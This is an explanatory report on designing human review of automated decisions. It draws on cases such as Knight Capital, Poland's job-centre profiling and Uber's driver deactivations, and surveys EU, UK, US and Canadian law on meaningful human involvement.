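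The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, described what followed in its October 2013 order against the firm. The software made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. It eventually lost more than $460 million on them, roughly $10 million for every minute the fault continued.

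Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, but this made it worse because the old function began to run on those servers as well. They had the authority to act and were watching at the right time, but they needed to find the cause, and each minute spent looking for it was expensive.

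Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected these trades, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Its monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm. At the average rate that morning, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic block at that point would have worked without anyone understanding the fault, and staff could have looked for the cause without further losses.

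Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. Nobody can approve or veto the braking in time, but a person can decide in advance how readily the car should brake, and adjust the setting later. A trading firm can set limits on its system in the same way. These limits will sometimes stop the system on a busy but normal day, so the firm has to weigh the cost of a needless stop against what it could lose in the time people need to notice a fault, understand it and act.

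More human review would also have helped Knight if it had come earlier. Nobody checked the technician's work, and the firm had no written procedure requiring a check. Comparing the code on eight servers takes little time or judgement and delays only the installation. Before trading began, the servers also sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them.

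### Who bears the cost of waiting

While a review is under way, the organisation has to decide what happens in the meantime. It can use a provisional measure, such as paying a benefit while an officer examines a doubtful case, hiding a post, or pausing the collection of a debt. Suspending the automated decision does less harm than letting it stand when

share of decisions that are wrong × harm of a wrong decision during the wait > share that are right × harm of suspending a right one

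Suppose that 3 per cent of the invented benefits agency's decisions to end insurance are wrong. To justify suspending all of them for a month, the agency would have to consider a month wrongly without insurance more than 32 times as bad as a month's cover for someone who isn't entitled to it. That may be true for a patient awaiting surgery, but probably not for everyone. If the agency can identify a group in which 25 per cent of the decisions are wrong, the month without insurance only has to be more than three times as bad. Provisional payment is therefore easiest to defend in cases where there is a specific doubt about the decision.

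The party that causes a delay isn't necessarily the one harmed by it. Meta controlled how quickly it reviewed posts, but the people in the images and those who saw them suffered when it was slow. Similarly, an agency that stops a benefit first and investigates later saves money for as long as the investigation lasts. If it has to keep paying, it has a reason to hurry. This is a good argument for putting the burden of waiting on the organisation, especially when claimants have no savings.

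Continued payment can also leave claimants in debt. If the agency decides after six months that a claimant was never entitled to the benefit, it may demand back six months of payments that the claimant has already spent on rent. The agency should tell claimants about this risk at the start, or waive repayment unless they concealed something. Waiving repayment costs taxpayers money, and some people will request a review just to be paid for longer, so the agency also needs a deadline for deciding reviews.

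A provisional measure should have an end date, and the organisation should decide what happens if nobody has reviewed the case by then. In Meta's second queue, the automated decision took effect if nobody reviewed it in time, even though reviewers were overturning most such decisions. Meta would have made fewer mistakes by leaving those posts up, except perhaps with the most harmful content.

Provisional measures work for rules as well as cases. An Australian tribunal sent some debts back to Services Australia, the benefits agency, for recalculation, which raised doubts about how the agency had assigned income to fortnights. The method differed from Robodebt's, and this time the agency paused about 13,000 debt reviews while it sought legal advice, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The pause left people waiting to learn whether they owed anything, but it kept a possible error in the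 rule from creating more debts.

### Four questions for choosing the moment

An organisation can choose its review points by answering four questions about the errors it expects.

1. Can the effect be undone? The answer should come from the affected person's side. An agency can restore insurance with one entry, but it can't give back a missed operation. If the effect is hard to undo, a person should review the decision before it takes effect, or the organisation should suspend it in the meantime. If a correction restores nearly everything, later review avoids delaying all the correct decisions.

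2. How fast does harm grow? The organisation should estimate how long people need to notice a fault, find its cause and stop it, and multiply that time by the harm per hour. If the result is more than it can accept, it needs an automatic limit. The same applies to AI agents that can run many commands in the time a person takes to read one.

3. When does the decisive evidence become available? A reviewer who acts before then can only repeat the software's reasoning. Often the organisation can get the evidence sooner by asking for it, as with payslips. If the evidence really does arrive later, the organisation should make a provisional decision and fix a date for the review.

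4. Do errors repeat across cases? If one mistake would affect thousands of people, someone should examine the rule and the software before launch. Case reviewers also need a way to report a repeated error to a person who can pause the system, which the tribunal members in the Robodebt cases seem to have lacked.

The answers can conflict. Removing a post may silence someone during an election, while leaving it up may expose someone else to abuse, and neither effect is easy to undo. In that case the organisation should choose the less harmful provisional measure and shorten the review. It may also need to review the decision at two different times because it expects two kinds of error, which is different from having a second reviewer look at the same file at the same time.

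The state could restore Davis's insurance, but it could not undo the weeks she went without treatment. The harm grew over days and weeks, so a person had time to prevent it. The decisive evidence was her real address, which she could have given to anyone who reached her. The software may have made the same mistake for other people, so Tennessee should have compared a sample of the new system's addresses with its older records before launch. Once the system was running, the state should have kept people insured until a caseworker had tried to reach them in some way other than by post.

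## Choose who has the knowledge and power to correct the error

A review can take place at the right moment and still fail because the reviewer can't correct the kind of error that occurred.

### Match the authority to the error

When someone believes a decision is wrong, the organisation can work out who should deal with it by checking the possible causes in order.

1. Are the facts right? If the software gives the right result once someone corrects the facts, the problem was a case error. A caseworker or a specialist in the subject can deal with it.

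2. Did the software work as intended? Someone can apply the written policy by hand and compare the results, or compare the system's predictions with what later happened to a large group of people. A mismatch points to a model error or faulty code. That is a job for the technical owner, the person responsible for maintaining the system.

3. Does the policy produce the wrong result? If the result is unlawful or defeats the policy's purpose, a policy official or lawyer with authority over the rule has to correct the rule error.

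4. Do people disagree about what the right result would be? They may agree about the facts, the software and the law, and still disagree about how many honest claimants an agency may wrongly refuse in order to stop one fraud. A senior official, a board or a minister should settle this, because it is a choice about values and acceptable risk.

Correcting one decision can require several of these people. Davis's wrong address, for example, required both a caseworker and the technical owner. Technical owners may be slow to admit a fault in their own system, so someone else should also have the power to pause it.

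### Six questions about each candidate

A job title doesn't show whether someone can do the review. The organisation should ask six questions about each candidate.

1. Do they know the subject? Someone who reviews a cancer treatment needs to know which treatments suit which patients. The law may also prescribe qualifications.

2. Do they know how the system fails? IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect treatments in a number of cases, and IBM relied on doctors to notice. The EDPS reports that many of them lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence, although they were specialists in cancer.

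3. Can they change the outcome? This means being able to change the decision itself, or the model or rule if that is where the error lies. Permission to write a comment is not enough.

4. Can they use that power without being penalised? Penalties include extra paperwork and missed targets as well as a manager's disapproval.

5. Are they independent of the first decision? People tend to defend their own work, and a reviewer may also have a second job that conflicts with the review. A recruiter whose task is to invite only the best candidates will find it hard to correct unfair rankings if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

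6. Are they available in time? An expert who visits on Thursdays can't review a decision that takes effect on Tuesday.

Few people will meet every requirement. The caseworker who knows a claimant best may have made the original decision, and an independent colleague will know less about the claimant. The organisation can then split the work, for example by asking the first caseworker for evidence and letting the colleague decide. If several experts are available, software can help assign each case to a suitable one.

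Knowledge of the subject and knowledge of the system's faults may also have to come from different people. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes subject experts from oversight experts, who have learned to detect AI failures. In the study, small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about using what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded. These impressions don't show that the second method catches more errors, but they are a reason to tell subject experts where a system tends to go wrong.

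### Four conditions for effective review

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out a more general test in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from the idea that people review AI systems mainly to reduce risk, and argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

A reviewer has causal power if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, and a broken one gives her only a "pseudo-option". For software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that she can disregard the ranking.

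Epistemic access means that the reviewer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would achieve. She doesn't need perfect knowledge.

Self-control means a reviewer can choose and carry out any available action. She may lose it because she is exhausted, or because the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.

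An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the other interests involved. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other conditions but use his power to overrule high rankings for people of colour.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If they are right, a reviewer without power or knowledge can't do the job and doesn't deserve the blame when it goes wrong. They define effective review but don't measure it or specify how much power or knowledge a particular job requires.

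Fear of punishment is hard to place among these conditions. Sterz and colleagues mention reviewers who leave a wrong output alone because changing it would require them to file a report, and treat this as a problem of intentions. The EDPS adopts the four conditions but says that reviewers who fear the consequences of an override lack agency. An employer that blames its staff's intentions will probably retrain or replace them, when it may only need to stop penalising overrides, so the question about penalties deserves a separate answer.

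### Polish advisers who rarely used their power

The advisers in Poland's job centres could override the profiling software but had good reasons not to. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the software gave each unemployed person points for their answers to 24 questions, and more points meant worse job prospects. More than 22 points put a person in the second group, and more than 59 put them in the third. People in the third group lost access to most training and employment programmes, but they kept free health insurance without having to look for work.

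An adviser had to type a justification to change someone's group, and the software warned her that it recorded all such changes. According to ministry figures in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, advisers changed 0.58 per cent of classifications. Yet 49.3 per cent of advisers had changed at least one, so staff not knowing how doesn't fully explain the low rate.

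Advisers rarely overrode the software, but probably not because they trusted its results. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 44 per cent of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. These answers don't measure how many classifications were wrong.

Advisers had little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each adviser, and the average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The EDPS says the local managers who discouraged or prohibited overrides were afraid of scrutiny from higher authorities.

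Advisers had to write a reason when they corrected a wrong classification, but not when they accepted one. The ministry could inspect those reasons and needed them to learn where the software failed. It could have kept the requirement and also asked advisers to justify a random sample of the classifications they accepted, so that they could not count on avoiding questions by agreeing with the software.

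Some advisers influenced the results less openly. The questionnaire listed 22 obstacles to finding work, but not homelessness. One adviser told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she entered "too much competition" if she thought the real obstacle was the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third group, whatever the score. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) also found that staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. A false answer entered for a good reason didn't appear in the records as an override, so the ministry couldn't learn from it. The unemployed person couldn't see the answer or appeal against the result.

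The advisers were also partly reviewing their own work, because they had selected the answers to 16 of the 24 questions.

Even a fearless adviser with plenty of time could have corrected only individual classifications. The scoring gave every woman an extra point and anyone who had registered mainly to get health insurance four points. Ministry officials had also adjusted the formula to divide the unemployed into groups of roughly predetermined sizes. These were choices about who should get scarce help, and they needed to be made by an authority that answers to voters. In 2018 the constitutional court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the software could use. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

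### English exam advisers who had no power

In England's 2020 exam grading, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power over the algorithm. The algorithm based grades partly on each school's past results, so a strong student at a school with weak results could get a lower grade than her teacher had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for statisticians, offered to help review the algorithm, but the EDPS reports that it faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

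A teacher could explain why a particular student deserved a better A-level grade, and statisticians could estimate how many students the algorithm would grade wrongly. But neither had the authority to decide how many wrong grades were acceptable to keep grades comparable between schools and years. That decision belonged to the regulator and ministers, who should have made it publicly before the results came out. Instead, the government abandoned the algorithm's grades within days of publishing them, after students had protested.

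An advisory group can be useful without a veto. Ofqual could have promised to answer its advisers' objections in writing before it released the grades, and let them publish both the objections and the answers. This might not have led to a better decision, but ministers would have found it harder to say later that nobody had warned them. A non-disclosure agreement prevents this kind of pressure because advisers can't make their objections public.

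### Blame without control

A reviewer with little control may still get the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the reviewer takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after an automated system failed and the crew had to fly the plane by hand. The EDPS attributes the crew's failure partly to a poor understanding of the automation and to a reliance on it that left them unprepared. It also cites Elish's argument that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute. If investigators stop at "pilot error", they miss the airline's training and the design of the cockpit, so the next crew may face the same problem.

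The threat of blame may not make a powerless reviewer more careful. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash. The experiment did not measure how closely people watched the drone, but an employer would be unwise to rely on reviewers' sense of responsibility if its system gives them no meaningful choice.

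The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose that meaningful human control requires being able to trace a system's outcomes to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The system must also respond to the relevant human reasons.

An organisation can apply the tracing requirement before launch by writing down who is responsible for each error it expects. If the list makes a job centre adviser responsible for a faulty scoring formula, the organisation has to give her power over the formula or, more sensibly, name someone else. In a large system, there may be no one who understands every part. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility, provided that each has enough power, knowledge and self-control with regard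 to the risk. Traceability does not guarantee a good decision, though. The officials who chose England's exam algorithm presumably understood it and could have changed it.

### One reviewer, two reviewers or a panel

Adding a second reviewer seems likely to catch more errors. If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of wrong decisions, and their misses are independent, only 9 per cent of wrong decisions (0.3 × 0.3) will get past both.

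Reviewers who read the same file are unlikely to make independent errors. Suppose that 20 per cent of the wrong decisions look correct on paper, as Davis's did, so that both reviewers always miss them. If each also misses 12.5 per cent of the rest, each still misses 30 per cent overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), but together they now miss about 21 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.125). The second reviewer would do more good by telephoning claimants than by reading the same file.

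An agency can check whether two reviewers tend to miss the same errors by giving both 100 wrong decisions for which it has established the right answers. If each misses 30, and 21 of those are the same decisions, their misses are far from independent.

The agency also has to decide what happens when two reviewers disagree. The table shows one day at the invented benefits agency, when it makes 30 wrong decisions and 970 right ones. Each reviewer misses 30 per cent of the wrong decisions and wrongly changes 2 per cent of the right ones, independently of the other reviewers.

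| Arrangement | Errors missed | Wrong overrides | Total wrong | Files read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 30.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| One reviewer | 9.0 | 19.4 | 28.4 | 1,000 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 2.7 | 38.4 | 41.1 | 2,000 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 15.3 | 0.4 | 15.7 | 2,000 |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 6.5 | 1.1 | 7.6 | 2,051 |

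If either reviewer can override a decision alone, the agency catches the most errors, but wrong overrides leave it with more wrong decisions than if it had no review. Sending disagreements to a third person works much better and adds only about 51 readings a day. But the agency would need more than 80 reviewers to read every file twice at 15 minutes each, and it has ten, so double review is realistic only for a small group of decisions, such as those where an error would be especially harmful. If the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, they will also agree on wrong answers that the third person never sees.

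The EDPS describes two versions of the four-eyes principle. In sequential review, the second person sees the first person's decision and confirms or challenges it. In parallel review, each person decides without knowing the other's answer. The EDPS considers sequential review well suited to work where there is time for reflection. It also lets the second reviewer easily ask the first for reasons. But people who have seen an answer tend to notice the evidence that fits it. Sterz and colleagues describe this effect for software outputs, and it probably applies to another reviewer's decision too. If the aim is to catch errors, both reviewers should record their answers before comparing them.

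A panel is slower and more expensive than a single reviewer, and discussion won't supply knowledge that none of its members have. Panels are most useful for disputes about values, where members can represent different interests. For example, a panel that decides how much fraud to tolerate could include claimants as well as finance officials. Members should write down their views before the discussion so that the most senior person doesn't decide the outcome by speaking first.

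Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority. It is worthwhile when that person can do something the first reviewer can't, such as pause the software or waive a rule. Having a manager read the same file with the same powers only adds a second review, and one that costs more.

### Write escalation rules that work when nobody answers

An escalation rule should name a role, a deadline, a deputy and a default outcome in case neither the person in that role nor the deputy responds. The invented agency could use these rules for decisions to end someone's insurance:

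| Problem | Who decides | Deadline | Deputy | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A caseworker doubts the facts in a file | Senior caseworker | 2 working days | Senior caseworker in another team | The claimant stays insured |
| Three files in a week contain the same error | Technical owner | 4 working hours | Engineer on call | The software stops making that type of decision |
| A caseworker thinks a rule is unlawful | Head of legal | 5 working days | Another senior lawyer | The agency pauses decisions under the rule |
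| Managers disagree about acceptable risk | Chief executive | 10 working days | Deputy chief executive | The previous policy stays in force |

The rule should name a role rather than a person because people change jobs. The deputy needs the same powers as the person they replace, or the case will wait until that person returns. The deadline should depend on how quickly harm grows, so the technical owner has only four hours to deal with a repeated error.

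If the software's decision stood whenever nobody answered an escalation by the deadline, a manager who disliked overrides could block them by ignoring messages. With the defaults in the table, a manager who wants a termination to go ahead has to reply. The agency should also count unanswered escalations, since a role in which deadlines are regularly missed needs more staff or a different person.

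These defaults give caseworkers considerable power. One mistaken complaint about a rule could hold up thousands of correct decisions, so the agency might require a second caseworker to support the complaint before a pause begins. It would also need a different default for new applications, such as temporary cover until someone decides the case.

Caseworkers should be able to escalate without their line manager's permission. In Poland, some of the managers they would have had to ask were forbidding overrides. Complaints about a rule should go directly to the lawyers responsible for it, even if they work in another department, because in the Robodebt case the crucial legal advice apparently never left the department that had asked for it.

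## Check the arrangement against the law

An organisation has to check both how many errors its reviewers correct and whether they satisfy the law, because they can do well on one and fail the other. Several of the main rules changed in 2026 and others start to apply in 2027 or 2028, so the dates matter as much as the wording.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, describes two roles for human review in data protection law. Review determines whether a decision counts as "solely automated", and it is also something an organisation may have to provide. If a caseworker properly considers a file before a claimant's benefit ends, the decision is hers and the special rules for automated decisions don't apply. If nobody considers the file, those rules do apply, and the claimant can usually demand that a person look at it afterwards. An organisation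 should know which role each reviewer has, because the first kind of review happens before the decision takes effect and the second happens after.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the loss of a benefit or the refusal of a loan. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

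Article 22 doesn't describe the reviewer, but guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, do. They require someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data, including anything new from a person who has asked for the review. The guidelines also say that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", a passage the Dutch regulator quotes in its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025).

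The guidelines therefore cover the evidence a reviewer considers as well as the reviewer's power to change a decision. A caseworker who could reverse any decision but looked only at the software's output would not meet them. The guidelines don't explain how far a reviewer must go to find a decisive fact that is missing from every record, as Davis's real address was.

Software may still choose which cases people examine. The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that public bodies can use automated risk selection without a specific law if a person then meaningfully assesses what should happen to the people selected. The body must first investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination, then reassess it periodically. This advice would allow software to pick out suspicious unemployment claims, but not to then collect money automatically, as happened in Michigan.

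### Scores that settle the decision

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by buying a score from another company and having its own employee sign the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, limited this approach in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision.

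The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court was also concerned that a different ruling would leave a gap in protection, because the lender often can't explain the score and the agency, which can, wouldn't have to explain it to the applicant.

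The ruling does not specify how often a lender must depart from a score to avoid drawing strongly on it. Rare departures are also ambiguous, because reviewers may agree with a score after careful thought or without reading the file. If an organisation's staff depart from the software as rarely as Poland's job centre advisers did, the organisation would need other evidence that its staff were making the decisions, such as the reasons they recorded in a sample of cases.

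### Uber's drivers and token review

Uber's software could deactivate drivers' accounts, which cut off their income from the platform. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found largely in favour of drivers who had challenged these deactivations. Uber had argued that people reviewed the deactivations, but the court found that the reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The court also ruled that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions.

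A separate complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers reached the French regulator, CNIL, in 2020. The case went to the Dutch regulator because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the fine concerned temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

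Uber will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the company considers the fine disproportionate and says people are now involved in the decisions and drivers can challenge them. The 2023 ruling is the more useful of the two for an organisation that already has reviewers, because it concerned reviews that took place and still didn't count.

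Hennis, a consultant, points out that the duty under Article 22 belongs to the organisation that decides about the person, regardless of who built the software. A supplier can promise accurate software and good records, but its contract can't put a competent reviewer in the customer's office. That advice is sound for the customer, but after the SCHUFA ruling the supplier may have duties of its own if its customers rely heavily on its scores.

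### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would replace Article 22's prohibition and its limited exceptions with something weaker. Under the Commission's wording, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

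Member states removed this change from an early compromise draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. On 21 October 2026 they agreed their negotiating position on the wider package (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not yet adopted a position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Article 22 therefore keeps its original wording for now, but anyone designing a system for launch in 2027 should check again before it goes live.

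### What the EU's AI Act will add

The GDPR applies to decisions about people, while the AI Act regulates the systems themselves. The AI Act's strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support isn't defined, but it is the closest either article comes to requiring enough staff and time.

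Under the Act, if a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the organisation can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest, if they consider it disproportionate. The Act's preamble suggests that it may be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically, and that one of the two people may be the system's operator.

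The Act requires separate verification, but it doesn't require the officers to use different evidence. Two officers who compare the same blurred photograph with the same face can comply and still make the same mistake. An organisation could go further and have one of them check the person's identity documents.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law it adopted on 29 June 2026, according to *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (Society for Computers & Law). According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for employment and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Until 2 December 2027, an employer in the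 EU that uses AI to reject applicants has to comply with Article 22 but not with Articles 14 and 26.

For online platforms, the law already regulates review after a decision takes effect. A platform may remove a post automatically, but if the user complains, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act doesn't let it decide the complaint by software alone. As Verfassungsblog (2025) points out, the platform needs "appropriately qualified staff" for that.

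### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. The regulator, the ICO, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

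Organisations in the UK can now automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records, which matters to an agency that pays disability benefits. Police forces have parallel rules in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), which count a decision as significant only if its effect is adverse.

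A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but when organisations judge whether involvement was meaningful, they must consider how far they reached the decision by profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act also lets ministers specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

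The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. According to the summary of the regulator's position in *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a page on the legal directory Chambers and Partners, the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A weekly audit of past rejections, however thorough, would therefore leave those rejections solely automated.

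ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies the test to recruitment. Human involvement is meaningful if a person makes the final decision to progress or reject each candidate. It must cover every candidate, not only those with high scores, and helping to design the scoring model isn't enough. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and a recruiter carefully reads the 50 applications with the highest scores. The software has then rejected the other 450 applicants, who are the ones most likely to want a human decision.

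The guidance isn't settled. The impact assessment for the draft guidance refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently (ICO, 2026). As of November 2026, the regulator had not yet issued its statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for informed and independent reviewers and stronger data protection safeguards around automated decisions, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) proposed a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. It also objected that large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to identify the risks. These proposals are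 not yet binding. The government had two months to respond, and the deadline passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### California and Canada

Just Tech's *Co-opting or centering the human worker in the digital age* found American bills that require human "oversight", "meaningful review", "affirmative review" or a human "final" decision-maker. The bills often don't make clear whether the person decides from the start or only hears appeals.

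California's privacy regulations are more precise. They apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. To count as human involvement, a person must meet three conditions:

1. They know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
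2. They review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
3. They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If the reviewer fails any of the three, the business must give people notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out. It can skip the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations do not cover public agencies, so a Californian version of the invented benefits agency would have to check other laws for its duties.

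Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments and ties the amount of human involvement to the harm a decision could do. A department answers a questionnaire that assigns its system to one of four impact levels. Level I decisions have small, brief, reversible effects, while Level IV decisions have very large, irreversible ones. At Levels I and II, the software can decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and the department must define where in the process people intervene.

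Systems with more serious impacts need more senior approval. The department's deputy head, its most senior civil servant, must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system. Canada therefore requires people with different powers to decide first on the system and then on each case. Under such a rule, a deputy head could have refused to launch a scheme like Robodebt. The weak point is the questionnaire, because a department that underestimates the harm can avoid both requirements.

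### Refusals that only a clinician can make

Some American states specify the reviewer's profession. Health insurers often refuse to pay for treatment because they consider it medically unnecessary, and states have begun to allow only clinicians to make that judgement.

Since 1 July 2026, Arizona's HB 2175 has required an insurer's medical director to review each case individually before the insurer refuses a claim or a request for advance approval on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and can't rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, including software.

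Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has prohibited software from denying, delaying or modifying care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues involved can decide whether care is medically necessary. A dermatologist with full authority might therefore not be a lawful reviewer of a decision about a heart operation. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

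These laws let insurers approve treatment automatically. This makes sense if a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval, and it saves reviewers' time. If 100 of the invented agency's 1,000 daily decisions were refusals, its ten reviewers could spend 36 minutes on each refusal instead of 3.6 minutes on every decision. The agency would have to find wrongful approvals another way.

### What the laws leave open

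None of these laws limits how many cases one person may review in a day or sets a minimum time for each. Arizona requires a medical director to review every refusal individually, but if 300 arrived in a six-hour day, the director would have 72 seconds for each. This matters because insurers have had doctors refuse claims in bulk.

The missing limit could encourage poor review. With 15 minutes for each case, the invented agency's reviewers can decide 240 cases a day. The other 760 would be solely automated under European law, so the agency would need an exception and safeguards for them. If it instead gave all 1,000 cases 3.6 minutes each, it could claim that none was solely automated. A regulator might reject the claim, but only after a complaint or investigation. The agency could protect itself by timing how long a competent reviewer needs to open the relevant evidence and reach a view,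 and by not counting anything shorter as review.

The laws also cover only some of what makes a reviewer effective. They usually require knowledge and authority but seldom address what happens to reviewers who often disagree with the software, although fear of repercussions was one reason Polish advisers kept wrong classifications. Arizona requires independent judgement but leaves the medical director on the insurer's payroll. An organisation can fill these gaps voluntarily, for example by prohibiting managers from setting targets for the number of overrides.

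### Does a right to a human decision protect people?

The legal scholar Adam-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considers the reasons for such a right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He would rather strengthen people's ability to shape and contest automated decisions, with human involvement "before, after, and above the loop". Green's finding that reviewers often don't correct errors supports his argument.

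Others think the right is valuable and governments are weakening it. Computer Weekly reports that Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the UK's approach, including the 2025 Act, had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making". The Uber litigation partly supports her side. Drivers used the right to win in court, and a regulator used it to impose a very large fine. They didn't have to prove that the software was inaccurate, which would have been difficult because Uber held the data.

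But the fine came six years after the complaint, and a driver can't wait that long for income. The cases also show that the right is easiest to enforce when nobody reviewed the decision or the review was a formality. It is much harder to enforce when a reviewer reads each file for three minutes and usually makes the wrong decision.

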